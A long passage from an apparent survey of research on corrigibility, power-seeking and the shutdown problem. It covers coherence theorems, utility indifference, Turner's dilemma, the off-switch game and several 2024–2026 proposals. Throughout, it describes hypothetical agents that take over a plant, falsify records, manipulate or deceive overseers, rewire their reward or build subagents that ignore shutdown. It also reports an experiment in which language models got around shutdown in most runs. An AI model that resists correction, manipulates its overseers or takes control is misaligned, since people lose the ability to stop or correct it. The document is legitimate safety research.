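- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse.

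We can assign a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Shah regards the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to choose between, and infinitely many lotteries, but a utility function covers them all with 100 numbers. The axioms don't restrict which outcomes get the high numbers. If the outcomes are whole histories, the axioms don't exclude any observed behaviour either, because an agent only lives through one history and we can always suppose it liked that one best. In a world without chance, where the agent can predict everything, transitivity is nearly all that remains of the axioms, and Shah thought it should seem very odd to infer a catastrophe from that. He does worry about agents that pursue goals,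 but he thinks the worry needs evidence about what people will build, which the theorem alone doesn't supply. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* reaches the same conclusion about observed behaviour, and even a critical reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound.

Restricting the utility function to states doesn't exclude much behaviour by itself, because an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting its preferences. One possible fix is to rule out indifference, on the grounds that a randomly drawn reward function almost never leaves two courses of action exactly tied. Another is to treat histories as the same outcome if nobody is likely to care about the difference between them. Two robots that twitch in different random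 sequences then produce the same outcome, so no utility function can favour one sequence over the other. Both fixes make the restriction exclude more behaviour, but they do so by adding assumptions about which goals are realistic.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence may discourage a behaviour without ruling it out. The restaurant customer could make his swaps coherent by coming to value the waiter's running, but it seems more likely that he would notice the missing dollar and stop. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that training based on later outcomes will penalise strategies that go in circles, so we should not expect it to produce an agent that values going in circles for its own sake.

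Critics answered that this assumes the agent's success depends on later outcomes, which is the point in dispute. One critic imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care about finishing with the most pretend money but love to make the share prices show funny numbers. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody bothers to take. The reply was that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade for profit. That seems right where competitors can take an agent's resources, but an agent whose owner keeps paying for its electricity is under less pressure.

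The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to an earlier step in the argument. He claimed that no theorem shows that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must follow a strategy that is worse by its own preferences. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes the axioms and isn't about such strategies. Thornley thinks completeness is the doubtful axiom. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars represents its preferences.

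An agent with such a gap might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. It loses nothing by doing so, since it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which trades it will be offered.

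Shah responded with a small theorem of his own, which says that an agent nobody can money-pump never has circular preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that avoiding circular preferences falls well short of maximising utility. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether anyone had made the mistake.

Thornley's claim is compatible with the trivial function, because the trivial function fits whatever the agent does, including keeping the album, while Thornley's claim is that the agent has no utility function over the things it has preferences about. A designer therefore does not have to give an agent a complete ranking of outcomes, and a failure to find a safe ranking would not show that every capable agent is unsafe.

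### Remaining in control and ending up in control

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wants agents to judge plans partly by whether people stay in charge, has argued that utility functions that score only end states leave out what a power penalty is meant to protect. He contrasts "The humans will ultimately wind up in control," which describes a final state, with "The humans will remain in control," which also concerns everything that happens before then. An agent could satisfy the first by disempowering people now and restoring their power much later.

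In the workshop example, we can give the robot 22 steps and a new action, "return", which hands the plant back to its owners. The robot could stay at the bench and make 22 widgets, leaving the owners in control throughout. Or it could take the plant, make 60 widgets in 20 steps and then return it. The owners hold the plant at the end in both cases, so an end-state function that counts widgets and adds a million for owners in control scores the takeover higher, 1,000,060 to 1,000,022. The takeover would still score higher if the bonus were a billion.

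A function of state-action pairs handles the case easily. Suppose it adds 1 for each widget and subtracts 2 for every step the robot spends making widgets in the plant. The takeover then scores 60 − 40 = 20, which is less than the 22 for staying at the bench, so the robot stays. The difficulty in this example comes from scoring only the end state. Outside the workshop, though, the designers would still need a formula that measures control.

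Byrnes thinks many human concepts extend over time in this way. Going to a football match involves what you do there, who you go with and what you expect to happen, as well as where you are when it finishes. People plan with such concepts all the time, and he expects future AI systems could too.

One critic thought that even a history was not enough, because control concerns what *would* happen if people wanted something else. An owner who never reaches for the off-switch is in control only if the switch would have worked. A sufficiently detailed history includes the switch's wiring, so a ranking of histories can in principle take this into account. Byrnes suggested scoring each history from the outside by whether the AI in it was correctable, taking into account what the AI's own program was trying to do. The critic replied that this creates a problem of self-reference. If the highest-scoring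 histories contain an AI that runs some simple strategy, an AI that searches through all strategies and picks that one is running a different program, so it does not get the highest score.

### Two objections from the final state

States can contain records of the past, which is a good reason to doubt the line Byrnes's argument draws between end states and histories. If a logbook records every event as it happens, an agent that cares only about the logbook's contents in the far future cares, in effect, about the whole history. In the workshop, the logbook could list who holds the plant at each step. An end-state function could then subtract 2 for each line with the robot's name, and the robot would stay at the bench.

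Byrnes replies by considering two extreme cases. If the agent can tamper with the logbook, it will. If erasing the entries takes one step, the robot can take the plant, make 57 widgets, erase the entries and return the plant, all within 22 steps, and 57 widgets are much better than 22. If nobody can ever tamper with the book, Byrnes accepts that the function works, but he thinks it is then more helpful to describe the agent as caring about histories, because the book just carries the history into the end state.

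The real world lies between these extremes. The critic who proposed the logbook pointed out that the world is full of records, and thought it impossible to falsify all of them consistently and in secret. This is a fair point about present-day agents, and suggests that an end-state function could discourage clumsy takeovers. The argument is weaker for a very capable agent, which only has to falsify the records that its utility function uses. If those include people's memories, the agent also has a reason to tamper with them.

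The objection can also be made from physics, without assuming that anyone keeps records. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact state of every particle at midnight on 1 January 2050 determines everything that happened before. Even if someone burned a letter, its contents would survive in the motion of the smoke and the light. Every ranking of histories up to that midnight is therefore also a ranking of possible final states, so some ranking of final states must favour people remaining in control.

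Byrnes accepts this but calls it an irrelevant technicality. Even a simple preference, such as telling the truth right now, would turn into an unfathomably complicated preference about the arrangement of atoms in 2050. He leaves open whether some end-state function would make an agent accept correction from now until then, but says there may be none that anyone could realistically define.

This claim is weaker than impossibility, but it is the one that matters to designers. It also depends on how the state is described. With a coarse description, such as widgets on the shelf and keys in the owner's pocket, Byrnes's example shows that no end-state function can penalise a takeover. With a perfectly detailed description, some function can, but only by inferring the past from the arrangement of atoms. A designer who wants to penalise a takeover would do better to let the function depend on the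 takeover directly.

### Whether history functions make power less attractive

Letting the function depend on history doesn't automatically remove the incentive to gain power. One critic of Byrnes objected that, according to Turner's results, preferences over histories lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. On AXRP, Turner described a result that seems to point the other way. If a utility function can depend on everything the agent does and observes, and the world is deterministic, then just as many functions favour one action as another in every situation, so there is no instrumental convergence. If the function depends only on what the agent observes, however, the convergence is very strong.

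A small example shows how both can be right. An agent decides whether to shut down, then issues two commands, each "left" or "right". If it is on, each command moves it into the room on that side. If it is off, the commands have no effect and it stays in the same dark state. The utility function assigns a separate random value to each thing it can distinguish, and the agent picks the one with the highest value.

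| What the function grades | Possibilities if off | Possibilities if on | Shutdown is best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state only | 1 | 2 | 1 function in 3 |
| Sequence of states | 1 | 4 | 1 function in 5 |
| Commands and states together | 4 | 4 | 1 function in 2 |

With ten commands instead of two, shutdown is still best for one utility function in three if only the final state counts, but for only one in 1,025 if the sequence of states counts. The second result supports the critic, and it arises because an agent that stays on has a new choice at every step, and each choice can affect the utility of the sequence. If the commands count as well, shutdown is best for half of the functions however many commands there are, because a function can assign different utilities to "left, right" and "right, left" even when the agent is off and the commands have no effect.

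The balance in the bottom row therefore comes from functions whose value depends on commands with no effect, and hardly anyone would write one. Turner concluded that the result depends heavily on how people specify the objective. So the count doesn't show that a designer's history function will be safe, and the earlier counts didn't show that it will be dangerous.

The disagreement was also partly about words. The critic was thinking of preferences about what happens in the world as a result of the agent's choices. Byrnes meant to include any preference that isn't purely about the future, such as a preference not to turn left at this moment. That preference ranks all histories in which the agent turns left now below all the others. It gives the agent no reason to gather resources, because nothing the agent could do later would change its score.

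Byrnes thinks how far ahead an agent looks matters more than whether its utility function takes states or histories. An agent that cares how the world will be in ten years will almost certainly want power. An agent that cares only about the next five seconds, and adopts new preferences after that, has much less use for power, and one that cares only about what it is doing now has no use for it. Having someone read the book every year for a thousand years is a goal about a history, but an agent that maximised the chance of achieving it would have strong reasons to stay switched on and control the printing of the book.

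## Why accepting correction does not fit a ranking of end states

An agent that can stop its overseers from switching it off or changing its goals also keeps all its other power, including any it gained through a loophole in a penalty. This makes resisting correction the clearest case of keeping power. It is also easier to study than a takeover, because researchers can model it with only an agent, an overseer and a button. If nobody can write a utility function that makes an agent leave one button alone, a penalty that must also cover loans, software updates and persuasive e-mails is unlikely to work.

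*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. It defines an agent as corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair or report broken safety measures, and stays correctable as it modifies itself or builds other systems. An ordinary utility maximiser has reasons to do the opposite. Suppose it maximises U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U\*. Switching to U\* would score badly by U, so the agent has a reason to hide the mistake.

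Soares and colleagues considered penalizing an agent for deceiving people, blocking its shutdown button or building machines without one. They rejected the idea because the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to influence their beliefs that the penalty didn't cover. They thought building a program that runs such a search was a mistake, even if the search would probably fail. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerator to counteract the heat. Instead, they wanted a utility function that gave the agent nothing to gain from resisting correction.

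### What a shutdown should be worth

Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and takes a final action. The designers have one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine them so that the agent

1. shuts down if someone presses the button,
2. has no reason to prevent the press,
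3. has no reason to cause the press,
4. builds other systems only if those also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S if someone presses it. Whether the agent interferes with the button then depends on how much a shutdown is worth to it. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, a shutdown is worth c, and the programmers are 50 per cent likely to press the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of U_N to lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5c. Lowering the chance is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is better if c is below 7.75. Raising it is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is better if c is above 10.25. The agent therefore leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25.

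If interfering loses the agent 0.1 units of utility instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the agent can give up utility to change the chance of a press, a low enough c makes it prevent the press and a high enough c makes it cause one. The less utility the agent loses by interfering, the closer c has to be to the value of normal operation, and a very capable agent can probably interfere with little loss. Setting c too high is also dangerous because an agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that people press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which proposes building agents that want to be shut down, claims to have an answer to this.

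No fixed c stays correct for long, because the value of normal operation changes. If the agent wins the lottery, it can achieve much more by staying on, and a shutdown worth 10 is no longer enough.

### Compensating the agent

Armstrong's proposal, *utility indifference*, adjusts the value of a shutdown as circumstances change. In the three-step model, the agent gets U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S + f if someone presses it, where

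f = expected U_N if unpressed − expected U_S if pressed

and the designers' formula recalculates f for each possible first action. The first term compensates the agent for what it would have achieved by staying on. The second removes what it expects to gain from shutting down. On average, the agent then does equally well in both cases, so it won't give up any U_N to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because f doesn't depend on the final action and so doesn't affect which final action is best. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a more general aim, a switch between any two utility functions that the agent preserves without wanting anyone to press it or to leave it alone.

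Utility indifference fails the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose one version stops the machines when someone presses the button, and normal operation with it is worth 10. Another version ignores the button but saves a little work, so normal operation is worth 10.1. Even if U_S gives −1,000 when the machines fail to stop, the compensation for that version is 10.1 + 1,000, so the total after a press is still 10.1. The agent therefore chooses the software that ignores the button. It would not accept even a slight inconvenience to keep its machines stoppable, so the original agent could shut down as ordered while everything it had built kept running.

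A second failure involves a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, for an expected value of 5. Suppose the agent can build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected U_N in the unpressed case is 10, and the compensation gives the agent the same 10 after tails. Building the arm raises the expected value from 5 to 10, so the agent builds it. It behaves as if pressing the button after bad news prevented the bad news. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that people would shut it down.

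Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating the compensation might fix the second failure. They saw no easy fix for the first, because the method depends on compensating the agent for everything it loses in a shutdown. It also isn't clear how much U_N the agent should give up to keep its machines stoppable. If there is no limit, the agent may spend its whole budget checking and rechecking that they stop. Shutdown is also hard to define. For example, an agent in charge of a half-finished building might endanger people nearby if it let go of every crane at once.

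### Three places and an overseer

These results concern particular ways of combining two functions. In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021), Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, asked what any reward for the final state could achieve. VNM refers to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

His agent starts at place B, with A to its left and C to its right. It acts for ten time steps, and its reward depends only on its final state. At the first step it can go left, go right, stay put or disable correction. If it disables correction, it can move freely among the three places for the remaining steps. If it does anything else, an overseer redirects it, and it then follows the overseer's policy, which takes it to A.

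Turner calls an agent *weakly corrigible* to the overseer's policy if at least one of the agent's optimal policies does not disable correction, and *strictly corrigible* if none of them does. A weakly corrigible agent may be indifferent between accepting correction and preventing it, so it could still prevent correction.

If the reward can depend on whether the overseer corrected the agent, there are four possible end states: corrected at A, and uncorrected at A, B or C. As at the fork, we can shuffle the rewards among them. The agent is strictly corrigible only if "corrected at A" has the highest reward, which happens in at most 1/4 of the arrangements. If the reward depends only on the place, and the three places have different rewards, A is the best in 1/3 of the arrangements. But the agent is then only weakly corrigible, because it can get the same reward by disabling correction and walking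 to A itself. With n places, the fractions are 1/(n + 1) and 1/n.

These fractions alone show only that suitable rewards are rare. A designer who knows the overseer will choose A can give A the highest reward, but then the correction achieves nothing, since the agent would have gone to A anyway. People want to be able to correct an agent because they don't yet know where they will want it to go. Turner therefore asks for an agent that is strictly corrigible whether the overseer's policy leads to A, B or C.

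### The dilemma

For an agent to be strictly corrigible to a policy that leads to C, its reward R must satisfy

R(corrected at C) > the largest of R(free at A), R(free at B) and R(free at C)

where "free" means that the agent has disabled correction.

Suppose first that the reward depends only on place, so being corrected makes no difference and R(corrected at C) equals R(free at C). Strict corrigibility would then require R(free at C) to be larger than itself. The same contradiction arises for A and B, so strict corrigibility is impossible. Weak corrigibility to all three policies requires each place to be at least as good as the other two, so all three rewards must be equal and the agent has no reason to do anything useful.

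Suppose the designers reward correction itself. The places A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3, and being corrected adds 10. Accepting correction brings at least 11 and disabling it brings at most 3, so the agent is strictly corrigible to all three policies. But in another world, the overseer would leave the same agent alone unless it tricked him into correcting it. The agent tricks him, because it then gets at least 11 instead of at most 3. The designers' ranking of end states is the same in both worlds, so a ranking that leads the agent to cooperate in the first also leads it to manipulate the overseer in the second.

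One commenter objected that this second case leaves out the state in which the overseer could have corrected the agent but chose not to. Designers could give the lowest rewards to states in which the agent has disabled correction, and compensate the agent so that being corrected and being left alone are equally good for it. The agent would then have no reason to disable correction or to seek it. Turner replied that manipulation would still be among the agent's optimal policies, so it would not be strictly corrigible. The same commenter gave an example that supports Turner's conclusion. An overseer is about to correct the agent of his own accord, but the agent could instead manipulate him into it one step earlier and then erase his memory of the manipulation. Both courses end in the same state, so a ranking of end states cannot place the honest course above the manipulative one.

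Another argument from the same discussion doesn't involve manipulation. An agent in a hallway should walk to the right end when a switch is set to R and back towards the middle when it is set to L. Suppose a single utility function over states explains its walking, and the agent never minds when someone flips the switch. The agent starts in the middle with the switch at R. Walking to the right end must raise its utility, and flipping the switch to L must not lower it. Walking back to the middle must raise its utility again, and flipping the switch back to R must not lower it. The agent is now back in its starting state, but that state would need a higher utility than it had at the start, which is a contradiction. The agent could avoid this by taking on a new utility function at each correction, but then no single function describes it.

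### Rewarding actions as well as places

The proof covers only rewards for the final state, so another commenter restated the result more cautiously, saying that scoring only the final state isn't always enough to make a utility maximiser corrigible. On this view, corrigibility is a preference about methods, so designers should expect to need a utility function that scores the whole course of events.

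Turner had considered this and thought that rewarding the last action along with the last state would leave the analysis unchanged. Adding up rewards over all ten steps might help, because designers could then subtract reward whenever the agent disables correction. In the discussion, he mentioned a function of the whole history that rules out disabling correction and otherwise rewards the agent for its final place. It mostly works in this model and gives the agent no reason to get itself corrected, although manipulation can still score as well as any other behavior. Turner called such solutions hacky prohibitions. The commenter replied that Turner had just shown designers may need them.

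The commenter's case is stronger in the model because the one action that designers need to prohibit is labelled there, as it is in the workshop. Outside the model, an agent might prevent correction by copying itself to another computer or by reassuring a worried engineer, so a prohibition is hard to write for the same reason as a penalty on power.

AUP escapes the dilemma in a different way, by using what happens if the agent does nothing as its baseline, so its reward changes with the world the agent is in. Suppose the auxiliary goals give each place a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that the overseer has sent to A must stay there, so it achieves 1/2 on average, while a free agent can choose the best of three places and achieves 3/4 on average. If the overseer corrects the agent by default, disabling correction incurs a penalty of λ/4. If he leaves it alone by default, tricking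 him into a correction incurs the same penalty. The designers don't have to know in advance which world the agent will be in, or whether the overseer will choose A or C.

Turner didn't consider AUP a solution. It encourages an agent to accept shutdown only in a fairly narrow range of situations, such as when doing nothing leads to immediate shutdown. In the off-switch gridworld, the one-step version often disabled the switch. The flaws Armstrong found involving subagents also remain. In 2023 Turner added a note to the post saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it treated the reward functions used in training as if they were an agent's goals.

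### Nayebi's impossibility result

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states a broader impossibility result, which covers rewards that the agent collects at every step. The agent may see only part of the world, and it maximises the expected discounted sum of a single reward. Nayebi makes three assumptions about the environment:

- An "off" action leads to a state that pays 0 forever.
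- A "rewire" action replaces all later rewards with a constant that is more than twice the largest genuine reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people, but the reward function gives them a positive score.

Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment of this kind. The agent won't switch itself off if staying on is worth more than 0. It will rewire its reward whenever it can, and it will pass through a catastrophic state if the reward beyond it is large enough. In the workshop, rewiring would have to yield more than 6 per step, twice what the plant yields, so the robot would abandon widgets.

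This result depends mostly on its assumptions about rewiring. Without the rewire action, a designer could get the agent to switch off by making every reward after a shutdown request negative, so that the 0 for being off was the best available. The rewire action defeats this because its reward is always positive. The designer cannot penalize rewiring either, since the proof counts the new reward from the step on which the agent rewires. The result therefore applies to an agent that values any number it receives as reward, including one it has forged. An agent that judges rewiring by its present goals has no such reason to do it, since forged rewards do not advance those goals. Nayebi extends the proof to environments that depend on the whole history, but it still relies on the forged reward. Nayebi's remedy replaces the single reward with several, in strict order of priority.

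### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. His results are more general than those of Soares and colleagues because he doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The agent has preferences over whole courses of events and lotteries between them, and these preferences may contain gaps like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

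At some point the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, which might be 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. Under the conditions of Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause one. Even a slight preference is enough, because the agent loses nothing by interfering in this set-up.

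An agent could avoid both by having no preference either way. The Second Theorem suggests that this is rare in a useful agent, because an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to do its job will often prefer one side. Designers want patient agents for long projects, but by the Third Theorem, a more patient agent will give up more now to influence the button later. For example, a robot that makes one widget per step values its expected future widgets at 9 present widgets if its discount factor γ is 0.9, but at 99 if γ is 0.99. If a press would otherwise be certain, the first robot would give up almost 9 widgets now to prevent it, and the second almost 99.

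Thornley uses the theorems as a guide for designers. Designers can be sure that an agent won't interfere with the shutdown button only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. After a cursory look, Thornley reports finding no condition that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly help. His later proposal uses preferential gaps.

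### An agent that is unsure what people want

In these models, the agent learns nothing about whether its goal is right when someone presses the button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can learn from being switched off, because it tries to maximise a human's utility but isn't sure what she wants. The robot can carry out its plan at once without letting her intervene, switch itself off, or tell her about the plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

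Suppose the robot thinks the plan is 70 per cent likely to be worth 10 to her and 30 per cent likely to be worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 7 on average, because she will stop the plan whenever it is bad. The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving her in control of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never does better by disabling the switch, and does strictly worse if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Her pressing the switch gives the robot evidence about what she wants, which a power cut caused by lightning would not.

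Even if she makes the wrong decision one time in five, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4, which is still better than acting. But if the robot studies her until it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 7.9, so the robot disables the switch. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason to defer to them.

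Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise the trade-off, and they think ignoring the human is right in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer him an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between the robot's certainty and the human's irrationality. Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the robot permanently unsure, because a robot that is too unsure about what people want isn't much use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

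A confident robot does little harm by ignoring a mistaken human if the robot is right, but it is dangerous if it is wrong because its designers gave it a bad account of how to learn what people want. Soares and colleagues had described a case in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing their displeasure. The agent is uncertain only about whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, so it drugs people and resists attempts to stop it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. It finds that agents with an incorrect model of the reward can fail each of the requirements for corrigibility. This matters because an off switch is meant for when everything else has gone wrong, including the agent's method of learning.

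*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this line of work with Thornley's by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human.

### Asking for less

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) contends that arguments about existential catastrophe need a much narrower claim than the one these models address. For that purpose, an agent must shut down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, must not try to prevent such requests then, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent that resists shutdown in harmless cases can still meet this standard. Thorstad also drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it from causing a catastrophe.

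Dropping that rule removes the second half of Turner's dilemma in cases where a catastrophe threatens. But designers who reward correction only in those cases need a formula for identifying a catastrophe in advance. Thorstad also sets aside the requirements that an agent repair its safety measures and stay correctable as it changes. These requirements matter for an agent that builds other machines, because it might shut down on request after building a subagent that won't.

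Thorstad disputes one of the six conditions he identifies in Thornley's First Theorem, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, Thorstad tells him to drop it, and he does. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but given that Thorstad has asked, he would rather drop it. Thorstad thinks an artificial agent could have such conditional preferences, and that Thornley's model leaves them out because nobody in it asks the agent to shut down.

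Thorstad adds such a request to the model and argues that, as in the off-switch game, it gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. He also argues that an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes is no longer indifferent between complying and tampering, even when everything afterwards is the same. He concedes that neither point applies to an agent that is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. But he says that anyone who expects agents like that has to argue for it, and that "agents won't always do what we want" is a much weaker claim than "agents will cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning".

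The second change is a preference about histories, since it depends on whether someone made a request and how the agent responded. Thorstad's reply is therefore compatible with Turner's proof, and it gives designers a reason to look beyond end states. It is less helpful to designers who write the utility function by hand, because their agent will respect people's wishes only if the function rewards doing so. The penalty on power was supposed to spare them from specifying what people want. The reply is stronger for systems that learn from large amounts of human behaviour, which may pick up such preferences without anyone writing them down.

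Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence of shutdown resistance too weak to support fears of catastrophe. In the study he examines most closely, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 per cent for its o3, but only to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to put shutdown above everything else lowered its rate to 2 per cent. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. No model in the main study faced a task in which carrying on would have caused significant harm, so the results are little evidence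 about the cases that concern Thorstad.

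## Objectives built in other forms

Turner's dilemma applies to agents that rank end states, so designers can try to avoid it by scoring something other than end states. Three recent proposals come with proofs. Nayebi scores an agent's obedience separately from its work, Hudson rewards an agent for its choices at the moment it makes them, and Thornley proposes agents with no preference about how long they stay switched on. All three try to remove an agent's reasons for holding on to power when people want to take it back, rather than penalizing power in general.

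### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi gives the agent five objectives, listed here from most to least important:

1. *Deference*: 1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for a person's answer, −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access*: minus any change the agent makes to the probability that the off-switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. *Truthfulness*: 1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
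4. *Caution*: minus an AUP penalty, calculated from the agent's beliefs because it may see only part of the world.
5. *Task*: the ordinary task reward, between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ that get smaller down the list. To stop the lower objectives from outvoting the higher ones, Nayebi requires

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/m

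where m is the smallest impact above zero that the caution score can register.

If B is 1, m is 0.1 and α₅ is 1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all the conditions. The workshop robot wants to expand into the plant, which is worth 1 to its task. Being switched off is worth −1, and the robot is sure that its owner will refuse and switch it off. If we count only deference and the task, expanding without asking scores −34 + 1 = −33, while asking scores 34 − 1 = 33. Asking and then lying to get approval would gain 2 on the task but lose 44 on truthfulness. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent following the best policy always asks, tells the truth, leaves the switch alone and keeps the caution score at zero.

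Keeping that score at zero can make the agent useless. With these weights, the smallest impact that the caution score can register lowers the agent's utility by 2.1, more than the whole range of the task reward. An agent asked to make an omelette would do better by persuading its owner not to want one than by breaking eggs. In effect, the strict ranking sets λ to an enormous value. Nayebi suggests a version that ignores impacts below some threshold, which would let the agent work. Designers would then have to choose the threshold, which presents much the same difficulty as choosing λ.

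The agent also has to ask before every action, and whether its obedience benefits people depends on the answers it gets. Nayebi gives an example in which a plan is worth −2 to people and switching the agent off is worth −1, but the overseer approves everything, so the agent does harm even though it obeys perfectly.

A more formal objection is that five weighted numbers add up to one number, and Nayebi's no-go result is that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment the result covers. Nayebi replies that the gaps between the weights make the sum behave like a strict ranking. That is true while the rewards come from the formula, but if the agent could forge a large enough reward, the no-go proof would apply to the weighted sum too. The version published in February 2026 adds a penalty for changing the agent's values, but a forged reward would replace that penalty along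 with everything else. A true ranking, in which the agent compares its options on deference first and looks at the next objective only to break ties, would not be a single number. With the weighted sum, designers must make sure the agent can't rewrite its reward, and Nayebi expects them to hard-code the values.

The guarantee is also much weaker over many steps, because each safety margin must exceed everything the agent could gain later by misbehaving now. In the longer version of the paper, Nayebi says that suitable weights exist only if γ is below one third at best. The stated conditions seem stricter. The bound on later gains, E, is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. The conditions require α₂, α₃ and α₄ to exceed E and α₁ to exceed 2E, so the weights must add up to more than 5E, which requires γ to be below 1/11. Even one third is too low to be of much use, because a workshop robot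 that short-sighted would stay at the bench without any safety measures.

For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards but doesn't work through the proof. Small errors in the learned objectives also accumulate. With γ at one third, the bound on the probability of a violation is nearly 30,000 times as large after ten rounds as after one.

Nayebi's model includes subagents through a labelled action that creates one and copies all five objectives into it. This leaves open Armstrong's question of what counts as a subagent. No algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent that someone has later tampered with will ever break the rules, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. All the evidence consists of proofs. The longer version suggests ways to estimate each objective in current language models, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness, but the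 2026 version says the results are not a ready-made solution for them.

### Rewarding a choice as if the agent could refuse correction

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to change only how an agent responds to correction, without altering how it does its work. In the main example, an agent walks to a target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off to one side disables such requests. If the designers penalise the agent for refusing a request, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it loops back to the tile to trigger a request. They could penalise the button press too, but in a larger world they couldn't list every way of blocking a request.

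Hudson first gives the agent a way to refuse at no cost. Each action includes a decision to accept or refuse any update that arrives through an official channel, where an update can be a new goal or a shutdown. The agent's reward is then

reward(action, accept or refuse) = Q_G(action, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts

G is the original goal. Q_G(action, refuse) is the total discounted reward the agent predicts under G if it takes the action, refuses updates and keeps pursuing G. δ (delta) is a fixed bonus. The agent gets this reward when it selects the action, before carrying it out. The agent's new discount factor is 0, so it ignores all later rewards.

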